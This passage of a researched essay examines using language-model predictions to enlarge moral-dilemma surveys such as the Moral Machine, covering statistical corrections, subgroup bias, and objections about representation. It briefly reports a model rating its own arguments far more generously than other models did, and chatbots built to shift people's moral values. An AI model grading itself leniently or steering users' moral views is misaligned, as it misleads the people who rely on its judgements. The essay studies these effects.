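| Correlation r | 1,000 extra predictions | 10,000 extra predictions | Unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,020 | 1,038 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,065 | 1,125 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,143 | 1,294 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,325 | 1,803 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 1,681 | 3,793 | 5,263 |

With unlimited predictions, the formula becomes n / (1 − r²), so at r = 0.35 the gain can't exceed 14%. The predictions don't account for the rest of the variation in people's answers, and only surveying more people can average that out. Using a better model helps far more than collecting more answers from a weak one.

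### The gains so far

The most relevant test, the mixed subjects study, used moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, including Broska, it added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. A survey with 13 dilemmas per session, like the Moral Machine, could collect the extra 1,275 decisions from about a hundred more visitors.

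Other tests used ordinary surveys. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) combined two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, with census records of more than three million people. The records contain facts such as age, education and income but no survey answers, so the models had to predict them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used a set of behavioural economics questions and a large political survey.

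| Human data | Source of predictions | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 decisions in moral dilemmas (Broska and colleagues) | language models | up to 13% |
| Two social surveys, 100 human answers (cited by Hullman and colleagues) | language models | up to 14% |
| Health survey, 46 outcomes (Wei and Zhu) | GPT-5-mini | 2.6% |
| Opinion survey, 37 outcomes (Wei and Zhu) | GPT-5 | 2.8% |
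| Behavioural economics questions (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | GPT-4o | 3.7% |
| Political survey (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% |

The last two gains are converted from published reductions in squared error. The first two are the best results in their studies, while the other four are averages over many questions, so moral dilemmas may not be easier to predict than opinions. Jessica Hullman puts the best gains across such demonstrations at about 15%, even when there is far more simulated data than human data.

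She attributes this partly to the low noise ceiling in psychology. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest results imply a ceiling for their dilemmas of about 0.81 in correlation, and a model that reached it would make a survey of 1,000 people as precise as one of nearly 3,000 without the model. People's inconsistency alone therefore can't explain gains of only a few percent.

A larger obstacle is that models often have only a few demographic facts about a person, and these are weak predictors of that person's answers. More facts might not help much. Wei and Zhu describe a contest in which 160 teams predicted how teenagers' lives had turned out from thousands of facts about their earlier years. The best models explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship and less for the other outcomes. If predictions explained 23% of the variation in survey answers, they would raise the effective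 sample size by about 30%.

In Wei and Zhu's tests, conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys did better than language models. The conventional models gained 12.2% on health and 7.5% on opinions. But a new moral trade-off survey has no earlier rounds to train on, which gives a language model an advantage. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini reached a correlation of 0.44 without any training answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 with 100 training answers and needed nearly 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini.

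### What changes for trade-off weights

The formula for an average applies unchanged to the Moral Machine's character features. For these features, the AMCE is 2p − 1, where p is the share of dilemmas in which people spare the favoured side, so it has the same effective sample size as p.

A model can predict choices accurately and still not reduce the number of people a survey needs. People save humans over pets in about 80% of dilemmas. A model that always predicts "humans" is right about 80% of the time, but its predictions never vary, so they can't correlate with people's choices and the best λ is zero. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found the same problem in their data. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with people on average, but the best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 behavioural economics questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was zero for 40 of the 133 political questions.

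To make the estimated weight of age more precise, a language model has to predict when people will depart from their usual choice, for instance because the young group is crossing on red. An ordinary regression on the other features of the dilemma can account for many of these departures. The language model improves on this only if it captures something the regression misses, such as how several features combine or how respondents differ.

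Calculating exchange rates requires logit coefficients instead of AMCEs. The correction also works for these coefficients, but researchers apply it to the equations that determine them rather than to the answers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan extend their method to the coefficients of conjoint surveys. The gain for a coefficient can differ from the gain for an average, so a researcher has to calculate it for the coefficient she wants. In Wei and Zhu's health data, GPT-5-mini's average gain was 2.6% for averages but less than 1% for coefficients that describe differences between demographic groups.

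Some moral comparisons involve separate questions, such as the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. The researcher then corrects two averages and subtracts one from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives estimators for such experiments that are unbiased even in small samples, under stated design conditions. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe free software with seven estimators, one of which ignores the predictions. The others differ mainly in two respects:

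- They can use one λ for both versions or a separate λ for each, which helps if the model predicts one version better than the other.
- They can use one prediction per case or ask the model to predict each case under both versions. Whatever makes a prediction too high in both versions then partly cancels in the difference.

An unbiased estimator is right on average across many samples, but its estimate from any one sample can still be far from the true value. In the guide's invented example, the true effect is 0.3, but the 200 human answers alone give an estimate of 0.50. The other six estimates range from 0.15 to about 0.37. A researcher who ran all seven estimators and then picked one would have the kind of freedom Cummins warns about, so she should choose the estimator in advance.

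The software also divides a budget between people and predictions. With $5,000, at $5 per human answer and one cent per prediction, it recommends surveying 970 people and getting two predictions for each of 7,500 additional cases. This is expected to be as precise as surveying about 1,900 people, while $5,000 spent only on human answers would buy 1,000. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example's predictions to correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.77 in one version and 0.64 in the other. If the correlation were 0.35, spending $4,800 on 960 people and $200 on 20,000 predictions would give an average about as precise as one from 1,087 people.

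### What breaks the correction

The method assumes that the model makes the same average error on the unanswered cases as on the answered ones, so the questions in both sets have to be the same. If people answer dilemmas with one or two lives at stake and the model also predicts answers to dilemmas with five, its error may change with the number of lives, and researchers can't detect that from the human answers.

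The model also must not have learned from the human answers used for the correction, or it will look more accurate on those cases than it is elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues point out that this condition is weaker than the ban on training leakage that applies when a model replaces people entirely. A fresh human sample meets the condition even if the model was trained on the published Moral Machine results.

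The human respondents must be a random sample of the population the researcher wants to describe, or she must be able to weight them to represent it. Prediction-powered inference removes the model's bias but not any bias in the human sample. If the human sample were the Moral Machine's volunteers, the method would estimate the average view of people who visit such websites.

People in a sample matched to the census may still hold atypical moral views. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares a nationally representative sample from 2024 with one from Prolific, a popular platform for recruiting participants. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its participants were more educated and more liberal, and expressed less moral concern for AI.

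Another danger of online panels is that respondents may let a chatbot answer for them. Wei and Zhu cite several warnings that AI-generated answers could make survey data more uniform and undermine online surveys. Suppose that people save humans over pets 80% of the time, and that 10% of participants paste the dilemmas into a chatbot that always saves the humans. The measured rate rises to 82%, and the AMCE rises from 0.60 to 0.64. If the chatbot resembles the researcher's own model, its answers also raise r. The estimate then looks more precise even though it is further from what people think, and no statistical correction can detect this from the answers alone.

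### Small groups

Correcting a model's predictions for the whole population can make its estimate for a subgroup worse. Suppose a model's estimate is 12 points too high for men and correct for women, and half the respondents are women. Its average error is 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from every prediction leaves the estimate for men 6 points too high and makes the estimate for women 6 points too low. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which correcting for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

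Each group therefore needs its own correction, based on human answers from that group. This limits how much a model can help in surveying small minorities, for whom extra precision would be most useful. At r = 0.35, even unlimited predictions make a sample of 40 people only as precise as a sample of about 46. With so few people, the estimate of the model's error is also unstable, and the usual confidence intervals become unreliable.

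The correlation may also be lower within a group than overall. Tigre and Souto cite an early study of simulated American voters in which the correlation with real answers was above 0.9 overall but about 0.02 among political independents. With a correlation that low, the model's answers add essentially no information about independents.

### When to trust, correct or abandon a simulated panel

Tigre and Souto developed a procedure for companies that use models to simulate their customers, but the same reasoning applies to simulated respondents in moral surveys. They divide a panel's error into two parts, one from simulating the wrong people and the other from attributing the wrong answers to them.

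Suppose half the public is under 40. In age dilemmas, people under 40 spare the young 80% of the time and older people do so 70% of the time, so the true average is 75%. In a simulated panel, 80% of the members are under 40, and they spare the young 90% of the time. The older members do so 70% of the time, as real older people do. The panel's average is 86%, 11 points too high. Having too many young members accounts for 3 of those points, and the young members' inaccurate answers account for the other 8. Reweighting the panel to half and half lowers the average only to 80%, because it doesn't correct those answers.

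Tigre and Souto recommend one of three decisions:

- **Trust** the panel only if human answers to the target question show that it is accurate enough. This evidence applies to one model version, prompt, population and time.
- **Correct** it if the researcher has a complete list of the people she invited, a record of who responded and the respondents' answers. She must also be able to defend the assumption that, among people with the same known characteristics, those who respond and those who don't would answer alike. Every kind of person must have had some chance of responding.
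- **Walk away** if tests show a serious failure. If the data needed for a correction don't exist, the procedure reports that no correction is available.

They tested the correction in simulations. When its assumptions held, the remaining bias was small as long as the researcher had correctly modelled either who responds or how people answer. But the 95% confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow, containing the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When people's decision to respond depended on their answers, the bias remained and the intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

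This kind of nonresponse is likely in surveys about moral dilemmas. Someone who thinks it wrong to choose between people by age may close the page instead of answering. If many do, the remaining answers will make the public seem to give age more weight than it does. The Moral Machine also had no list of invited people, since anyone could visit. By Tigre and Souto's standard, its data therefore can't be corrected to represent the public at large.

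### Deciding what to ask people

Models can also make a survey cheaper by helping to draft its questions. If people still supply all the final data, the model's errors can waste effort but can't directly bias the estimates.

Checking the questionnaire is the least demanding use of a model. Researchers have proposed using models to test attention checks, reversed questions and the rules that decide which question comes next. For a trade-off survey, a researcher could ask several models who dies under each option and rewrite any dilemma the models get wrong. Some of the dilemmas that models misread would be clear to people, so a few human testers still need to check the results. A model's bad answers can also reveal a flaw in the questions, as Llama 2's did with the unbalanced labels in Takemoto's dilemmas.

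Models are less reliable for finding which considerations matter to people. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 causal effects. The two it got wrong were smaller effects, and much of psychology research concerns small effects. Other researchers have proposed using models only for comparisons, such as which of several interventions works best, and not to estimate effect sizes. Hullman and colleagues caution that such rankings are coarser than they look. A researcher who piloted a driving survey on a late version of GPT-3.5, which was nearly indifferent to age, might have dropped age from the survey and missed one of the strongest human preferences.

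Jessica Hullman also proposes using models to challenge a study's design by generating data that the planned analysis might handle badly. A researcher could ask for one data set in which everyone leans mildly towards the young and another in which a quarter of respondents always save the old. If her analysis gives the same result for both, she knows before recruiting anyone that she needs to ask each person more than one question about age. The simulated data only have to be possible, so it doesn't matter whether the model predicts people well.

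Finally, a model can help decide how many people should answer each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that, when questions are equally important and expensive, the number of people per question should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after using the predictions. Suppose human answers vary equally on two trade-off questions, and a model's predictions correlate with them at 0.7 on the first and not at all on the second. With 1,000 people and unlimited predictions, about 417 should answer the first question and 583 the second.

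For a new survey, this remaining variance is unknown. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimated it from the wording of the questions, using a program trained on other questions for which they had both human and model answers. Compared with dividing people equally and using no model, the combined method reduced squared error by 11.4% for the behavioural economics questions and 10.5% for the political survey. Most of the improvement came from how they assigned people to questions. Part of it may not require a language model, since survey statisticians have long known to assign more people to questions whose answers vary more. If the program gets the variance wrong for a question, the survey estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because people still answer every question.

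## What follows if an AI system's objective is built on simulated weights?

Suppose a designer gives an AI system this objective:

score = lives saved − w × rules broken

Here w is the exchange rate, in lives per broken rule. If breaking a rule would save n people, breaking it scores n − w and keeping it scores 0, so the system breaks the rule when n is greater than w. With w = 2.5, it breaks the rule only to save three or more people, while with w = 0.8 it breaks the rule to save even one.

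Suppose the designer took w from a simulated respondent, and five reasonable prompts gave five values between 0.8 and 4.5. These numbers are illustrative, but models' answers do change with the prompt. According to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave the utilitarian answer 43% or 71% of the time on some prompts, and on others mostly refused or chose the opposite. The table shows what the system would do with each value of w.

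| People saved by breaking the rule | w = 0.8 | w = 1.6 | w = 2.5 | w = 3.4 | w = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 1 | breaks | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | breaks | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | keeps |
| 5 or more | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |

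The choice of prompt doesn't affect the decision when breaking the rule saves nobody or at least five people, but it determines the decision in some of the cases in between.

How much this matters depends on how often those cases come up. Suppose the public's value is 2.5 and the system faces 1,000 decisions about breaking a rule. Breaking the rule would save nobody in 900 of them, one person in 60, two in 20, three in 10, four in 5 and more in the remaining 5. By the public's standard, a system with w = 0.8 gets 80 decisions wrong, while a system with w = 4.5 gets 15 wrong, although 4.5 is further from 2.5. On the public's scale, the first system loses the equivalent of 100 lives and the second loses 12.5.

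A weight can also be wrong even when all five prompts lead to the same decision. Suppose crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room lowers the risk of a death by one in a million. The system could not cross the line under any value in the table, but only because the formula treats crossing a painted line like a grave breach. The designer needs separate weights for different rules, and comparing prompts won't reveal that.

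### Models as the standard for other models

A designer might also use simulated weights to train or grade other AI systems, which risks circularity. The first model learns from human text and, increasingly, from text that other models wrote. The designer treats its answers as the public's weights and trains a second model to follow them. The second model's output then ends up in the training text of a third.

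Suppose that people consider breaking a rule as bad as losing 2.5 lives, but the first model puts the figure at 1.5. If the second model learns this value perfectly, no test that uses the first model as the benchmark will reveal the error. A fresh human sample would expose the gap and could correct it, but the designer used simulation to avoid collecting one.

Errors could also grow with each round. If people spared the young 75% of the time and each generation of models increased the log-odds by 50%, the rate would rise to 84%, then 92%, then 98%. The exchange rates would change too if only some weights grew. No published study appears to have followed trade-off weights through such a loop.

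Some evidence suggests that language models grade their own work leniently. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), language models debated policy in the role of Korean citizens. GPT-6-sol gave its own arguments 2.75 out of 3 for how well they were justified, while two models from other companies gave them an average of 1.95. The researchers therefore excluded GPT-6-sol from the judging.

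The developer's choices can also affect the simulated weights. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that some companies have a model critique and revise its own answers according to written principles. The weight a model gives to breaking rules may therefore partly reflect the company's principles. Neuman also warns that training can teach a model a restrained, conciliatory vocabulary, so that one moderate answer hides several incompatible human positions. A designer who finds a consensus in such a model's answers may be mistaking an effect of training for agreement among people.

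### Conversations that shift the human benchmark

Human surveys can avoid this circularity only while people's answers are independent of the models. Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that conversations with chatbots can change those answers.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall outcomes. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again after two more weeks.

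In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act led to a better outcome, and in the other ten it didn't. Comparing the two kinds separates concern for outcomes (U) from concern for rules (D):

U = P(reject harm | worse outcome) − P(reject harm | better outcome)

D = P(reject harm | better outcome) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm 90% of the time when it makes things worse and 50% of the time when it makes things better has U = 0.4 and D ≈ 0.83.

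Each chatbot strengthened the concern it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot.

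The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that did not talk to a chatbot. Participants also answered questions about 11 new policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot increased people's concern for rules, and this increase went along with less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot's effect on people's moral leanings did not go along with less willingness to vote for them. These policy results are weaker evidence than the shifts in the dilemmas because they come from a mediation analysis, which assumes that nothing else connects people's moral leanings to their policy views.

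Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate immoral acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a participant had rated above 5, and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

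The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. The control ratings are a poor check on this drift because they started near the middle and had little room to move. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for the change in ratings.

Researchers had told the chatbots in both studies to push in one direction, so an ordinary assistant's effect may be much smaller. But far more people use ordinary assistants. If a popular model equates a broken rule with 1.5 lives and its users drift from 2.5 to 2.2, the model will look more accurate against the next human survey even though it hasn't changed. The Moral Machine's answers are a useful baseline despite their age because they date from before such chatbots were in wide use. A later change in people's answers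 wouldn't prove that chatbots were the cause, since people change their minds for many reasons.

### Does a simulated respondent give anyone a say?

Another objection to simulated weights would apply even if they were accurate:

1. The weights in a public system decide who bears risk, and the people who bear it have a claim to a say in setting them.
2. A survey that sets the weights gives those people a say, because different answers would produce different weights.
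3. A simulated respondent's answer depends on a model's training and prompt. No affected person gives it, and none can change it by answering differently.
4. Replacing the respondents with a simulation therefore takes away their say, even if the simulation gets every weight right.

Neuman argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government can't fulfil a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. He calls this "technocratic ventriloquism". For the same reason, a perfect forecast of an election doesn't make the election unnecessary.

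The first premise is disputable, since engineers set many safety margins without asking the public. It is most plausible when people disagree about values rather than engineering.

The second premise is weaker. A survey of 1,000 people gives most of a country only a chance of being selected, and a volunteer website doesn't give everyone even that. The objection also loses force if the results only inform policymakers, as Awad and colleagues intended. Those officials answer to voters, so the main question about a simulation is then whether its evidence is good enough. The objection is strongest when the answers go directly into the system's objective, because nobody accountable then reviews them before the system uses them.

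Personal AI agents could avoid part of the problem if each citizen authorized their own and could correct it. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) acknowledges that such agents might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, with no more effort from citizens. But it argues that delegation removes the chance to change one's mind by engaging with people who disagree, and that the agents would probably be less diverse in their thinking than the citizens.

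Simulated debate doesn't seem to restore what delegation loses. In the study by Jang and colleagues, 35% to 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds, but most of this apparent persuasion didn't require other citizens' arguments. For five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier contributions.

### Could a simulation represent people whom surveys miss?

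Defenders of simulation can reply that surveys leave people out as well. Someone without internet access couldn't take part in the Moral Machine, and an imperfect simulation of her might be better than ignoring her. Neuman develops a related idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own place in society. A language model has no such place and was trained on descriptions of many, so its judgement might approximate a "view from everywhere".

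This reply assumes that the model can predict what the missing people think. Jang and colleagues tested that assumption where real answers were available for comparison. They had six models answer eight policy questions from Korean national surveys as 640 detailed Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The average gap between the simulated and real response shares ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points across the models.

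Based on the published figures, GPT-6-sol's overall shares missed the public's by an average of 31 percentage points. Guessing an even split on every question would have missed by only 9, because Koreans were fairly divided on most of them, but the personas were often nearly unanimous. For example, all of them favoured one policy on combining work and family that 61% of the public supported.

The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported a position more than another, the personas matched the direction 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. These were policy questions and the models answered without extended reasoning, so the results for moral dilemmas could differ. Still, these results give no reason to rely on a model to estimate the views of a group that nobody has surveyed.

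For such a group, researchers also have nothing to check the simulation against. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must validate a synthetic sample for each procedure and use, and can't infer its validity from a model's general abilities. These people are often missing from the training text too. Neuman notes that literate, affluent and well-connected people produce more of that text, and that marginalized groups may appear mainly through outsiders' descriptions.

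So the reply is weakest for the people it is meant to help. A designer could still use a simulation to work out which objections they might raise, which is roughly the role that both Neuman and Jang et al. favour. The designer would then have to find some of these people and ask them.

### Should people's answers set the weights at all?

The argument so far has treated human answers as the right target. Critics of the Moral Machine doubt that they are, partly because of who answered and partly because of which answers the website allowed.

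The Moral Machine's use of volunteers may matter less than one would expect. In 2019, Bigman and Gray gave simplified forced choices to American and British samples that roughly matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. The respondents' preferences ran in the same direction as those on the Moral Machine but were far more lopsided. When only gender differed, 87.7% would save women, compared with about 55% on the Moral Machine. Even a faint preference can decide a choice when the options are otherwise the same, so the two surveys would produce very different weights.

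The larger dispute is about forced choice. Bigman and Gray gave other participants a third option, to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it when the groups were men and women. They compare the Moral Machine to a survey that forces people to choose between Black and white victims, which might reveal a racial bias but wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that the public wants racist cars.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues object that only the third option left out the word "kill", and that describing it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would be just as accurate and much less attractive. They add that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so.

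Later wordings lowered the share who chose equal treatment, especially for age. In a second study, Bigman and Gray described a car that decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that ignoring age and gender doesn't tell the car what to do, so they offered 102 people three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the groups. The last column averages over these rules.

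| Choice | "Treat equally" | Ignore personal features | A specific impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Young or old | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| More lives or fewer | 39.7% | 17.9% | not asked |

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The final slider positions of 585,531 users confirmed the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. For gender, fitness, inaction and relation to the car, the most common position was equality. Social status was the exception, because people had favoured executives over the homeless in the dilemmas but favoured neither when setting the slider.

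The sliders aren't a neutral test either. Each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, and *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) suggests that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves.

Although the two sides disagree, both sets of data show that most people, given the option, don't want gender, fitness or status to count, and that most do want the car to save more lives. Whether people want age to count remains unsettled, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

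Even a perfect survey wouldn't show whether the majority is right. The philosopher John Harris compares the Moral Machine to settling whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that a majority can be wrong without being irrelevant, and that studies of professional philosophers haven't shown their moral intuitions to be more reliable. But they accept that if 70% of a population is elderly, a vote to save the elderly at the expense of the young shouldn't settle the matter.

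People's preferences also depend on the role they answer in. In research described by Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, participants thought cars should give passengers and pedestrians equal weight, but preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. A designer would have to decide whether to ask people as citizens or as customers.

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of Germany's ethics commission, forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. This rules out at least three of the nine Moral Machine weights (age, gender and fitness), however strongly the public supports them. Social status is also a personal feature, but the rule doesn't list it.

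The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It compares such programming to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows whom it will harm. The argument works only if the programming lowers the risk equally for every road user. Someone who usually walks alone might gain less than a family that travels together. The members did not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can't save them all.

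The report also denies that programmers can standardize genuine dilemmas in an ethically unquestionable way. On that view, the formula at the start of this section would be open to ethical objection even if w were accurate.

### Errors of simulation and moral errors

A model that departs from the human average has failed as a simulation, but it hasn't necessarily made a moral mistake. For example, late GPT-3.5 gives age almost no weight, which is a large error in simulating the public but is what Germany's ethics commission requires of self-driving cars.

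An accurate simulation can also be a poor basis for an objective. A model that favoured executives over the homeless exactly as strongly as the Moral Machine's visitors did would reproduce a preference that those visitors mostly didn't endorse when they could set a slider. Some departures from the visitors' choices are flawed both as simulation and as a basis for an objective, such as PaLM 2's slight tendency to save fewer people.

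A model's weights may differ from people's in a way that looks like a moral improvement but has a bad cause. If a model gives age no weight only because it misread the dilemmas, it may still give age weight in new situations. A designer who thinks age shouldn't count can set its weight to zero without using a model and explain why, and the people affected can challenge her decision.
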